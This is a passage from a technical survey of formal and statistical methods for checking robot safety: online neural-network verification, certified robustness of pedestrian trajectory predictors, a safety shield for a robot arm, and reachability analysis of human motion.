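An offline proof would have to cover every input set that might come up and every version of the network, and the outputs would have to satisfy the strictest limits that might ever apply. Wei and Liu consider this intractable in many cases. Their online version only asks, at each time step t, whether

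fᵗ(X(t)) ⊆ Y(t),

where fᵗ is the network with its present weights. The robot may use a prediction only after this check succeeds. If it fails, the robot has to stop and someone has to repair the network, a task that Wei and Liu leave for later work.

The check uses splitting and interval bounds. Starting from scratch at every step would be slow, but a person's motion and the network's weights change only slightly between steps, so most of the previous proof should still be usable.

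### Five ways to reuse the last proof

Wei and Liu explain most of their shortcuts on the small network from the first section, f(x) = 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x), whose output must lie in [−2, 12]. Splitting the input range [−5, 3] at −1 gave the output intervals [2, 10] for [−5, −1] and [0, 5] for [−1, 3]. Now suppose the input range widens to [−6, 3].

The first shortcut keeps the split at −1. The right-hand piece hasn't changed, so its result still holds. Only the left-hand piece, now [−6, −1], needs a new calculation, which gives [2, 12] and completes the proof. Reusing the old split is safe because a proof can use any set of pieces that covers X. An outdated split may give looser bounds, but it can't lead to a proof of a false specification.

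A verifier can reduce later work by checking a larger set than it currently needs. If it had checked [−6, 0] instead of [−5, −1], it would have found outputs in [0, 12]. When the left-hand piece later grows to [−6, −1], the program only has to confirm that this lies inside [−6, 0]. But the enlargement can't go much further. On [−6.5, 0] the output reaches 13, so the proof would fail even though the property holds on the original piece.

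The Lipschitz bound is another way to avoid recalculating the outputs. A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. Here L = 2, because the steepest part of the graph has slope −2. The left-hand piece has grown by 1, so no output can lie more than 2·1 = 2 outside the old interval, and [2, 10] grows to [0, 12]. The old interval ended 2 below the upper limit of 12, so this test can accept input growth of at most 2/2 = 1. The Lipschitz constant takes a long time to compute, but for a fixed network this is done only once, before the robot starts.

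When the weights change, the verifier can keep the old splits but has to recompute the outputs of every piece. To avoid recomputing them, Wei and Liu replace each weight with an interval. For example, the same network can be written as ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x), with the weight −2 allowed to lie anywhere in [−2.1, −1.9]. If the other weights stay fixed, the outputs on the two original pieces lie in [1.9, 10.5] and [0, 5.1]. Both fit inside [−2, 12], so the weight can drift anywhere in that interval without a new proof. Wider intervals allow more drift but make the bounds looser, just as a larger input set does.

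The last shortcut applies when only the final layer changes, as in the adaptable network of Zhao and colleagues. The verifier stores the bounds on the previous layer's outputs and reuses them. For inputs in [−5, −1], the left-hand neuron's output ReLU(−x) lies in [1, 5] and the right-hand neuron's output is 0. If the final weight changes from 2 to 2.1, the new output interval is 2.1·[1, 5] = [2.1, 10.5]. Computing it takes one multiplication per bound, regardless of how many layers come before.

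Enlarged sets and interval weights take time to prepare. Wei and Liu suggest preparing the next one in the background while the current one is still valid. This works only if each one stays valid for longer than the next takes to build. (Their formula for the number of parallel processes gives a smaller number when each one takes longer, which looks like a mistake.)

### How fast the checks were in 2021

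Wei and Liu built the shortcuts on NeuralVerification.jl and ran the predictor for 100 consecutive steps. Coverage is the share of the input set for which the verifier completed the proof.

| What changes | Time without shortcuts | Time with shortcuts | Speed-up | Coverage without | Coverage with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | 11.234 s | 0.954 s | 12 times | 99.93% | 97.01% |
| All weights | 11.55 s | 0.434 s | 27 times | 93.70% | 93.14% |
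| Last layer only | 11.402 s | 0.121 s | 94 times | 94.38% | 93.67% |

The speed-ups here are ratios of the times, while the paper's text gives rounder figures, such as 20 times when all weights change. Reusing the splits gave the first large reduction in time in each case. When all the weights changed, it cut the time from 11.55 to 3.904 seconds, and interval weights produced the remaining reduction.

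The paper reports these figures as "average computation time" without specifying whether they are for one step or the whole run of 100. The difference matters for a robot, since a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new picture every 33 milliseconds. If the figures are for one step, even the fastest check, at 0.121 seconds, takes nearly four frames, and the 0.954-second check takes almost 29. If they are for the whole run, these checks take about 1.2 and 9.5 milliseconds per step, and all the checks finish before the next frame arrives.

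The table also reports average coverage, which one can only measure at a single step, so it seems more natural to read the times as per step. But Wei and Liu describe their goal as reaching a "real-time level", which fits the other reading better. Anyone planning a robot around these numbers should probably assume the slower reading. The averages also don't show the worst case. When the input or the weights leave the prepared margin, the verifier must do much more work in that step, and this may happen just when the person does something unexpected.

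The experiment with shifting inputs also changed them very little. The limit on one of the nine input components rose by 0.001 per step, from about 0.9 to 1. Every input set therefore lies inside the final one, and a single proof for that set would have covered all 100 steps. The example still works as a test of speed, because a real robot wouldn't know the final range in advance, but it doesn't show a case that offline verification couldn't handle.

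Wei and Liu also varied the network size and the rate of change. The speed-ups mostly held for networks with three to seven layers and 20 to 120 neurons per layer, although the Lipschitz bound helped less in larger networks, whose Lipschitz constants tend to be larger. Faster changes reduced the speed-ups. This is a drawback for a robot working near people, because a check would be most useful when a person's hand suddenly changes speed.

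### What the guarantee leaves open

At 93.67 per cent coverage, the verifier leaves about 6 per cent of the input set unproved, though the network may well behave correctly there. Under Wei and Liu's rule, the robot shouldn't use the prediction until the check succeeds for the whole set. The shortcuts account for little of the gap, since coverage was only 94.38 per cent without them. More splits could close it but would take more time.

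The program estimates coverage by drawing random points from X and counting how many fall in a verified piece. This approximates the fraction of X's volume that is verified, which may differ from the fraction of real movements that fall in verified pieces.

A robot could use the verified pieces as guards, as Grese and Pasareanu suggest for their safe regions, but for this specification it is easier to check each prediction after the network makes it. A program can read off the predicted speeds and reject any that exceed the limit, which takes almost no time and needs no verifier. A proof over a whole set of inputs helps only if the robot needs to know in advance that the next few predictions will pass, or if the specification concerns several inputs at once, for example that sensor noise can't change the prediction by more than a few centimetres.

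The specification is also very weak. If every predicted component lies between −5 and 5, two successive values can't differ by more than 10, so the limit on speed already implies the limit on acceleration. The limit on speed is five times the highest speed in the input set. For a hand moving steadily to the left at speed 1, a predictor could predict motion to the right at speed 4 and still satisfy every condition. Tighter limits would rule out this prediction, but they would still allow predictions with a plausible speed in the wrong direction.

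### Newer ways to reuse a proof

The timings from 2021 are now mainly of historical interest, because verifiers are faster and there are better ways to carry results from one check to the next. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a complete verifier that also reuses earlier splits after a network changes. It starts from the old network's tree of splits, after modifying the tree according to how useful each split was.

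Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, reused the search tree and other intermediate results of a mixed-integer solver on the next problem. They tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits. When the second problem involved a different network, the average time fell from 978 to 350 seconds. But only 54 of the 133 cases became faster and 43 became slower, so a few hard problems account for much of the drop. The networks were chosen separately, so a predictor that has changed only slightly might benefit more. Bosman and colleagues used a simple solver to isolate the effect, and their times are far too long for a moving robot.

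Reuse can also be unsound if the new problem is broader than the old one. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) work out when reuse is sound for a fixed network. During a proof, the verifier finds combinations of active and inactive neurons that can't lead to a violation. It can reuse these combinations if the new input set lies inside the old one and the set of forbidden outputs hasn't grown. If the input set grows, as it did in Wei and Liu's test, it can't. Where the condition held, the method reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds on queries about a spacecraft docking task, and from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds on digit classifiers. For a robot, this favours checking a broad range of motion first and narrowing it as the person settles into a task.

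*Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) presents a method that stores a certificate for each property a verifier has proved and uses the certificates to guide retraining, so that the updated network keeps those properties. One could use Wei and Liu's interval weights in a similar way. If the robot refuses every update that would take a weight outside its verified interval, the proof remains valid as long as X stays the same. This limits how far the predictor can adapt, and someone would have to test whether it still adapts far enough.

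The timing also needs a proof, because the situation changes while the verifier runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) addresses this for neural certificates, which are networks that assign each state of a system a number to show whether it's safe. Its monitor observes the system every ε seconds, works out which states it could reach next, and verifies the certificate only for those states. If every check finishes within ε seconds and looks ahead by 2ε + h, the warning always comes at least h seconds early, where h is the time the system needs for a safe response such as braking.

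In their simulated satellite rendezvous, checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the control interval of 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier had failed to verify one of the certificates within two hours. These results are much better evidence for online verification than the 2021 timings, but the guarantee requires every check to finish on time, which an average can't show. Satellites are also easier to predict than people, because the monitor can use a satellite's equations of motion and thruster limits to calculate where it might be a few seconds later.

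### Turning a handwriting model into a graph

Simplifying the model beforehand can also avoid most of the work at run time. Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024) did this with models of human handwriting in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*. They used recordings of two shapes, an angle and a letter P, from LASA, a collection of 30 handwritten shapes. On these they trained networks with 20 ReLU neurons to predict how the pen moves from one time step to the next.

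Their method draws a box around the recorded movements and repeatedly halves it into cells. It splits a cell only if doing so gives enough information about where the samples lie, as measured by Shannon entropy, so areas with more samples end up with more cells. The angle needed 28 cells and the P needed 27. For each cell, a verification tool then computes an over-approximation of where the network can take the pen in one step. If this region overlaps another cell, the program draws an arrow to that cell. The cells and arrows form a finite graph, and a standard model checker can check properties of its paths without running the network again.

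Yang and colleagues asked three questions in computation tree logic, a language for statements about possible futures. For the angle, they found that some path from the starting cell leads to cell 12 and that every path from the starting cell goes first to cell 25. (The starting cell is numbered 28 in the text but 27 in the table.) For the P, they found a path that stays in cell 4 until it reaches cell 16.

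Two of the three results are weaker than the other because they state only that some path exists. The arrows include every step that the network can take from one cell to another, so a statement about all paths should carry over from the graph to the network, but a statement that some path exists may not. For example, one corner of cell A may lead to B, and the opposite corner of B may lead to C, so the graph contains a path from A to C even if the pen can never follow it.

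The result about cell 25 also depends on an assumption. The pen moves only a little in each time step and often stays in the same cell, which gives that cell an arrow to itself. Yang and colleagues remove these arrows, assuming that the pen never stays in a cell for more than 100 steps unless the model can keep it there forever. "Next" then means the next cell the pen enters rather than the next time step. The assumption relies on sampled trajectories, so the result isn't a full proof about the network.

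It is also not a proof about the writer. Yang and colleagues show that an arrow also holds for the real system if the network's outputs stay at least as far from the edges of the target cell as the network's largest possible error. One might be able to calculate that error for a machine with known equations, but nobody has equations for a person's handwriting, and the recordings only show the error at the points that people happened to write.

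Once the graph exists, searching it takes little computation, which would suit a robot that has to answer many questions about the same model. The method fits an adaptable predictor less well, because each change to the weights can change the arrows. It would also be hard to apply to Wei and Liu's nine inputs. Even halving each input's range once gives 512 cells, and cells that large would give little information about where a hand is going.

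## Certified robustness for pedestrian trajectory predictors

Predictors of pedestrian movement for self-driving cars and mobile robots are far larger than the handwriting networks of Yang and colleagues. A typical one takes a person's last eight positions, recorded every 0.4 seconds, and the recent paths of people nearby. It outputs the person's next twelve positions, covering 4.8 seconds. Because a person standing at the kerb may cross or wait, the predictor also draws random numbers so that it can produce many different futures from the same past.

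A pedestrian's recorded positions always contain some error, because a detector and a tracker estimate them from sensor data. An attacker could also add errors on purpose. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian who is about to cross the street. A small disturbance in the recorded path makes the predictor predict that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so the car keeps its speed and then has to brake hard or hits the pedestrian.

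Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues studied this weakness in several predictors in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024). In the supplement to the 2025 conference version, they searched for harmful changes to the input of one of them, EqMotion. The changes to a path had a Euclidean norm of at most 0.1 metres, which is about 3 centimetres per position when spread evenly over the nine past positions that EqMotion received. The attack raised the average error of the final predicted position from 1.12 to 1.73 metres.

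All of these researchers consider exact verification impractical for such predictors, mainly because of their size. Size alone is a weak reason, since α,β-CROWN has proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters. Randomness is probably the bigger obstacle. MID, one of the predictors they tested, is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path over many passes through a network. An exact verifier would have to bound all those passes in sequence, for every possible random draw. Sampling methods only require running the predictor and examining its outputs, so they work on any architecture.

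### TrajPAC: checking a simpler model instead

The tool TrajPAC fits a simple surrogate model to samples from the predictor and then checks the surrogate. *TRAJPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) begins with two definitions of robustness. Both let every coordinate of every recorded path change by up to r and measure the distance D between two predicted paths as the average distance between them over the twelve positions.

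- Label robustness: every prediction Y from an altered input satisfies D(Y, Y_true) ≤ s, where Y_true is the path the person actually took and s is a chosen limit.
- Pure robustness: for every prediction Y from an altered input, the original input has some possible prediction Ŷ with D(Y, Ŷ) ≤ s.

Pure robustness doesn't require the true path, so a predictor that is always wrong in the same way can satisfy it. In the experiments, the tool drew 20 predictions for each input and used only the closest one, which makes the test more lenient than it appears from the definitions.

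To check label robustness, TrajPAC draws altered inputs at random, runs the predictor on each and records the distance d between the predicted path and the true one. It then fits a linear formula w·X + b to these distances by solving a linear program, which chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise the largest gap λ between formula and sample. The highest value of w·X + b + λ over all allowed inputs is easy to compute, and if it is below s, the tool returns "yes".

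The fit needs at least

K ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1)

samples, where T is the number of past positions and N the number of neighbours. With confidence 1 − η, the formula is then off by more than λ for at most a share ε of randomly drawn inputs and predictions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues set both ε and η to 0.01. For a person walking alone, K is about 4,300, and with five neighbours it is about 20,300. To keep the final fit small, the tool first makes a rough fit and then adjusts only the most influential weights.

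One case with the predictor MemoNet, where the limit s on the error was 1 metre, produced all three possible answers as r increased. With r at 3 centimetres, the upper bound on the error was 0.98 metres, so the answer was "yes". At 5 centimetres, the bound rose to 1.12 metres, but the worst error the tool found was 0.87 metres, so the answer was "unknown". At 10 centimetres, the tool found a counterexample, an altered input with an error of 1.19 metres, so the answer was "no".

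The main test covered 15 recorded cases with r set to 3 centimetres. TrajPAC found counterexamples to label robustness in 13 cases for AgentFormer but in only two for MemoNet. On unaltered inputs, the two predictors had almost the same average error, 0.39 and 0.40 metres, so the difference in robustness would not have shown up in ordinary accuracy scores.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe the running time as "within seconds", but this excludes the time spent sampling. Fitting the formula took about a second or less. For the predictor Trajectron++, the tool drew 42,000 samples at about 52 per second, which takes 13 minutes. With MID, it drew only one sample every seven seconds, so even a reduced set of 7,000 would take about 14 hours.

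A "yes" from TrajPAC still allows violations in up to 1 per cent of random draws, and an attacker would look for those inputs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack on two of the predictors and found no violation in any case that TrajPAC had passed. This is reassuring, but such attacks can miss violations, as the hidden counterexamples in VNN-COMP showed.

### Smoothing the predictor

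Bahari and colleagues criticise TrajPAC because its guarantee depends on how the tool draws its samples. They use randomised smoothing, which modifies the predictor. The method makes 100 copies of the recorded path, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original predictor on all of them and takes the median of each predicted coordinate. The guarantee applies to the smoothed predictor, so the robot has to use it in place of the original.

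The noise turns a single input into a cloud of inputs. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the whole cloud moves by r, but the old and new clouds still overlap. Because of this overlap, an event that had probability p before the attack has a probability between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

afterwards. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose σ is 0.2 metres and r is 0.1 metres. An event with probability 50 per cent can then fall to 31 per cent or rise to 69 per cent, but no further. It follows that the median prediction after the attack must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the predictions before it. This holds for every change of that size, including the most harmful one, so there is no unprotected 1 per cent as in TrajPAC.

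A larger σ moves the two percentiles closer to the median, but the extra noise hides more of the person's movement. To reduce this effect, Bahari and colleagues pass each noisy path through a denoiser before it reaches the predictor. In the first version of their paper, the denoiser reduced the half-diagonal of the certified region around the final position from 1.20 to 0.78 metres at the same accuracy.

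Smoothing barely affected EqMotion's accuracy there, raising its average final error from 1.12 to 1.14 metres. The guaranteed worst-case error was much higher, at 2.07 metres. In the later supplement, which used a better denoiser and a subset of the data, it was 1.87 metres, close to the 1.73-metre error that the attack caused in the original predictor. The certified regions are still wide for a crowded place. In the first version, 57 per cent of EqMotion's regions contained at least one other person, although the smoothed predictions led to collisions in only 10.6 per cent of cases. A robot that avoided the whole region would often have little room to move.

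The 100 runs took less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card, which is fast enough for a system that receives a new position every 0.4 seconds. But the published pseudo-code takes the percentiles directly from the 100 samples, with no margin for sampling error. The 69th percentile of the samples could easily be the 60th or 78th percentile of the distribution they were drawn from. Bahari and colleagues object that TrajPAC is only probabilistic, but without such a margin their own regions are estimates of the guaranteed ones.

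The regions also cover only the predictor's output, whereas conformal prediction aims to cover the person's true path. If the smoothed predictor is wrong about where someone is going, the region is in the wrong place. When a predictor outputs several possible futures, the final version of the method certifies a region around each and reports the one with the smallest worst-case error. Picking that region requires the true path, which a robot doesn't know in advance, so it would have to keep all of them.

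### TrajRS and its certified radius

TrajRS, which comes from some of the researchers behind TrajPAC, extends this work by asking how far the input can move before predictions stop being safe. The answer is the certified radius R. In the main version, a set of 20 predictions counts as safe if the closest of them lies within an average distance s of the true path. The method works as follows:

1. Make n copies of the recorded paths and add Gaussian noise of size σ to each.
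2. Run the predictor 20 times on each copy and count the copies with a safe result.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the true probability of a safe result. The chance that p is too high is at most α, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues set to 0.001.
4. If p is above ½, and a representative prediction drawn from all the runs is also within s of the true path, certify the radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, report that the case cannot be certified.

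The formula in step 4 follows from the overlap of the two clouds. After a move of size r, the probability of a safe result is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This bound falls to ½ when r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

A second version of TrajRS, called "all possible predictions", covers nearly all of the futures the predictor can produce. It runs the predictor 1,000 times on each noisy copy and counts the copy as safe only if it can show, with the same confidence, that at least 99 per cent of the predictions are within s. Certifying one case with 1,000 copies therefore takes a million predictions.

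The number of copies, n, limits how large R can be. If all n copies are safe, the lower bound p satisfies pⁿ = α, because it is the value at which n safe results in a row would have probability α. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, p = 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.993 and Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 2.46, so R is 0.74 metres when σ is 0.3 metres. The published table gives 0.73, which is what a two-sided confidence interval would give, since it halves α.

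In that table, Trajectron++ and MID have a radius of 0.73 metres at every limit s from 2 to 5 metres. This is the largest radius that can be certified with 1,000 copies, so their true radii could be larger and could differ from each other. The figures for AgentFormer and MemoNet are more informative because they stay below this maximum. AgentFormer's radius grows from 0.25 metres at a limit of 3 metres to 0.70 at a limit of 5, and MemoNet's grows from 0.17 to 0.56. Neither could be certified at 2 metres. All these figures come from a single recorded person.

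The maximum radius grows slowly with the number of samples. It is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies, and reaching 4σ would take more than 200,000. But unsafe results reduce the radius quickly. If 950 of 1,000 copies are safe, p is about 0.925 and R drops to 0.43 metres.

R also limits the combined change to all the recorded paths. If only one person's path changes, an R of 0.73 metres allows a shift of about 26 centimetres at each of the eight positions. *TrajRS* formally defines a separate limit for each person in the scene, but its theorem covers only a limit on the total change. With three neighbours and equal changes to all four paths, each path can change by up to half of R.

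### What smoothing does to accuracy

The certified radius grows in proportion to σ as long as the predictions stay safe, but more noise also increases prediction error by an amount that depends on the predictor. The table gives the average error in metres on ETH/UCY, a standard collection of pedestrian recordings, counting only the best of 20 predictions.

| Noise σ | MemoNet | AgentFormer | MID | Trajectron++ |
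|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original predictor) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 m | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 m | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 m | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 m | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

MemoNet's error almost triples at σ = 1.0, while MID's falls from 0.27 to 0.21. Zhang, Jin and colleagues think the improvements come from how they combine the samples. They group all the predictions into 20 clusters and keep the most central path of each, which removes outliers.

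The scoring method may also contribute to MID's better score under noise. Someone walking at 1.3 metres per second covers about half a metre between recorded positions, so noise of one metre almost completely hides the direction of travel. MID is very unlikely to be predicting the person's movement better from such an input. More likely, the noise spreads the 20 candidates over a wider area and one lands near the true path, which improves the score. This is of little use to a planner that has no way to identify the right candidate.

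The improvement isn't consistent for MID either. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, where positions are in pixels, its error rose from 5.87 to 8.56 with noise of 1 pixel, but was 5.94 with noise of 10 pixels.

### What the certificate means for a robot

If the input moves by the full certified radius of 0.73 metres, the theorem guarantees only that a noisy run gives a safe result with probability at least one half, so some predictions may be unsafe. Raising that probability to 90 per cent reduces the radius to about 0.34 metres in the same example. The theorem also doesn't cover the representative path that the robot would receive. The program checks that path against the true one for the recorded input, but not for altered inputs. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed predictor, not to the original one.

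Whether a prediction is "safe" also depends on the true future path, which nobody knows while the robot is moving. TrajRS can therefore certify recorded cases before deployment, but it can't certify a robot's current prediction. The regions of Bahari and colleagues are more useful during operation because computing them doesn't require the true path.

The choice of s also matters. The main experiments used 2 metres for ETH/UCY. Suppose a pedestrian waits at the kerb for two seconds and then crosses at 1.3 metres per second, while the model predicts they will stay put. After 4.8 seconds the pedestrian is 3.6 metres into the road, but the average error over the twelve positions is only 1.2 metres, so the prediction counts as safe, even though this is the mistake that motivates the method. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also measured the error at the final position, which would expose it.

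Measuring a prediction against the recorded future makes sense if the change to the past path is a sensor error, since the person still walks the same way. If the person really moves differently, the altered path may be a false adversary, like those in the LEGO experiments. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, note that the recorded future may not be physically reachable from the altered past. When every position can shift by 26 centimetres, a turn towards the road can look like noise, and a predictor that ignores the turn counts as robust when it should have changed its prediction.

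Sampling time is another obstacle. The main experiments used 10,000 noisy copies per case, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested only 500 cases from each dataset because sampling took so long. At the speeds measured for TrajPAC, 10,000 samples would take about three minutes with Trajectron++ and 20 hours with MID. Faster hardware would help, but probably not enough for a moving car. The certificate can be computed offline, but the robot still has to process many noisy copies for every prediction.

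Schumann and colleagues used only 20 noisy copies and offered no certificate. They tested the defence on predictors of vehicle movement, with attacks that kept the altered paths physically possible. At a roundabout, an attack of up to 0.25 metres raised the average error of Trajectron++ from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 metres reduced the error under attack to 1.41 metres but raised the error without an attack to 0.34 metres. For another predictor, ADAPT, adding noise to the vehicle's control inputs instead of its positions improved accuracy both with and without an attack. Many robots could process 20 copies, but under the TrajRS formula with σ = 0.25 metres, that number could certify robustness only to changes of at most about 0.14 metres, even if all 20 were safe.

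## Checking a robot arm's actions against where a person could be

The guarantees described so far do not establish whether a robot arm's next movement could hit someone. A certified predictor can still be wrong about where a person is going, and a large control network may be too hard to verify. An alternative is to leave the control network unverified and have a program called a shield check each action just before the arm carries it out. The shield allows an action only if the arm could still stop before anyone reached it.

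*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a shield for a six-jointed arm on a table where a person also works. The policy is a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it tries out actions and keeps those that earn a reward. The shield uses only the network's outputs, so it would work the same way for a network with a billion parameters.

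### How the shield decides

Five times a second, the policy chooses a new target position for the joints, and an ordinary planner works out a movement towards it. The shield then runs through these steps 250 times a second:

1. Take the next 4 milliseconds of the planned movement and add a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a full stop.
2. Compute everywhere the person's body could reach before the arm has stopped.
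3. Compute the space that the arm sweeps during the 4 milliseconds and the braking.
4. If the two don't overlap, carry out the 4 milliseconds of movement and store the braking manoeuvre. If they do, start the braking manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle.

Braking in step 4 is safe because the shield has already checked the stored manoeuvre against everywhere the person could go before the manoeuvre ended. The person may have moved since the check, but only to places it covered. So if the arm starts at rest, it always has a safe stop available. The arm speeds up again once the shield can approve a new movement.

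To make step 4 fast, the shield encloses each body part and each link of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. Two capsules overlap only if their centre lines are closer than the sum of their radii. The comparison is slightly stricter than necessary, because the shield rejects a movement even if the arm would leave a spot before the person could reach it.

Even with the shield, a person can walk into the stopped arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as safe. The term for this approach in robot safety standards is speed and separation monitoring.

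### What it assumes about people

Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, in *SaRA*, describe the tool that computes the person's sets. Its simplest model assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from the safety standard ISO 13855. After t seconds, a body part must lie inside a ball of radius

r(t) = δ + 2t + b

around its measured position, where δ is the measurement error and b the size of the body part. In their tests, δ was 4 millimetres and b was 20.5 centimetres for a hand. The arm took 0.187 seconds on average to stop, plus a delay of 0.01 seconds, so r = 0.004 + 0.394 + 0.205 ≈ 0.60 metres. For the longest stop, which took 0.528 seconds, the radius is 1.29 metres.

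A second model also uses the body part's current velocity and limits its acceleration, to 50 metres per second squared for a hand. For a hand at rest, this gives a smaller ball than the speed limit does, but only for about the first 0.08 seconds. The third model assumes only that hands and feet can't get further from the shoulders and hips than the length of a stretched limb. Each model produces a set containing every position its assumptions allow, so the robot arm may move if any of the three sets stays clear of its path.

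Computing one set takes 2 to 6 microseconds on average, and computing all three takes 17.6. With the overlap checks included, the slowest run took 98 microseconds. Robot controllers typically issue a command every 500 to 4,000 microseconds, so there is time to check several people. Thumm and Althoff's complete shield needed 500 microseconds per check on a laptop, an eighth of its 4,000-microsecond cycle.

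Schepp and colleagues tested the tool on a real arm. One person walked up to it slowly, threw punches at its tip, tried to headbutt it and put down a box next to it. The arm stopped in time in every test, and all measured body positions stayed inside the computed sets.

But the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. A boxer's fist can travel several times faster than the assumed 2 metres per second. The tests relied on motion capture, which tracks markers on the person's body, and the shield can't protect someone the sensors miss. Schepp and colleagues leave the problem of people hidden behind objects to future work. Thumm and Althoff's proof also assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly.

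### What happened in training

Thumm and Althoff trained the policy in simulation with and without the shield. The simulated person replayed a motion capture recording of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench, with small random changes in position and starting time.

In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random targets. The moving arm hit the person in about 20 per cent of episodes without the shield and in none with it. Both policies reached the target in about 65 per cent of episodes, although the unshielded one learned slightly faster. With the shield, about 10 per cent of episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and another 25 per cent ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way.

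In the second experiment, the person always blocked the shortest path. The unshielded policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25 per cent later, and it never learned to reach the target. Each collision ended the episode, so the policy rarely got far enough to learn what worked. The shield kept episodes going, and the shielded policy learned to go around the person.

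The lack of collisions mainly confirms that the program works as proved. The effect on learning is more interesting, but it comes from a single recording of one person.

### The price of assuming the worst

The sets are large because they allow for a person lunging at the arm at any moment. A ball of radius 1.29 metres around a hand covers most of a workbench, and its volume is almost ten times that of the 0.60-metre ball. An arm that moves fast takes longer to stop, which makes the sets larger. In the test where someone approached slowly, the arm stopped as soon as its path overlapped the sets for the head and torso. Thumm and Althoff don't report how often their shield stopped the arm. The equal success rates suggest the stops did little harm in their first experiment, but a factory would also care about the time lost to them.

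One way to reduce the stops is to allow gentle contact. In *Online Verification of Impact-Force-Limiting Control for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Liu and Althoff let the arm keep moving if it can't reach the person or if a collision would stay below a force limit. The limit is 220 newtons for the first impact and 140 newtons for a trapped hand. They fitted their collision model to 84 collisions with the first author's own hand, so it doesn't cover other people or other parts of the body. Tracking the person still helped, because without it a collision had to be treated as possible at any time and the arm stayed slow throughout.

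A better model of human movement would also help, because people at work rarely lunge at full speed. But the shield would then have to allow for possible errors in the model.

### Bounding movement under a doubtful model

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing all the states a system can get into by a given time. It describes a set by a function V that is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside. As time τ passes, V follows the equation

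∂V/∂τ + max ∇V·f(z, u) = 0,

where z is the state, u an action, f(z, u) the rate at which the state changes under that action, and the maximum runs over all allowed actions. The maximum picks the action that pushes the edge of the set outwards fastest.

Suppose a person starts within a distance r of the origin and can walk at speed v in any direction. V starts as |z| − r. Its slope is 1, so the maximum in the equation equals v, and the solution is V = |z| − r − vτ. After time τ, V is zero or negative on a disc of radius r + vτ, the two-dimensional equivalent of the growing balls in SaRA. The equation becomes useful when the allowed actions depend on the state, because the shape of the reachable set is then hard to work out by hand.

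Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, used this to exclude unlikely movements. In their main example, the robot assumes that a person is walking to one of two goals and updates the probability of each goal as it watches the person move. The state includes the robot's belief as well as the person's position, because each step the person takes changes both. At each state, the method allows only directions whose probability under the belief is at least δ, and it treats them all as equally possible. If δ is zero, the result is the full disc. A larger δ gives a smaller set but may exclude movements that people really make.

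In one test, the person walked straight ahead, to a point between the two goals. A standard probabilistic predictor gave this route too low a probability, and the simulated robot collided with the person. Bansal and colleagues' set included the route because walking straight ahead was still fairly likely under the model, and the robot avoided the person. An experiment with a small wheeled robot and a real person had the same result.

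The method tolerates some errors in the model. Its guarantee requires that every action with probability at least δ under the person's true goal also has probability at least δ under the robot's belief. The set then contains every position the person can reach through such actions. A person who takes a less likely action can leave the set, so this is a weaker basis for a shield than a speed limit. The examples also model people with simple formulas, not neural networks.

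### What an adapting model could learn

A robot's belief about a person may start out wrong, so it matters how quickly that belief can change. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) treats the robot's learning algorithm as a dynamical system. The system's state includes the robot's current estimate, and its control input is the person's behaviour. Reachability analysis then gives the shortest and longest time the robot could need to reach the right estimate.

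They used the computed worst-case time to plan a left turn for a self-driving car. An oncoming driver may go straight or turn, and the car prepares for both until it can tell which. When the car stopped preparing for both after a fixed 0.33 seconds, it collided on average if it started by considering both equally likely or with the wrong guess. When it waited for the worst-case time, the closest distance between the cars averaged 0.54 to 0.58 metres. It also got closer to its goal than a car that prepared for both throughout. But the distances varied widely between runs, so the averages don't show that every run was safe.

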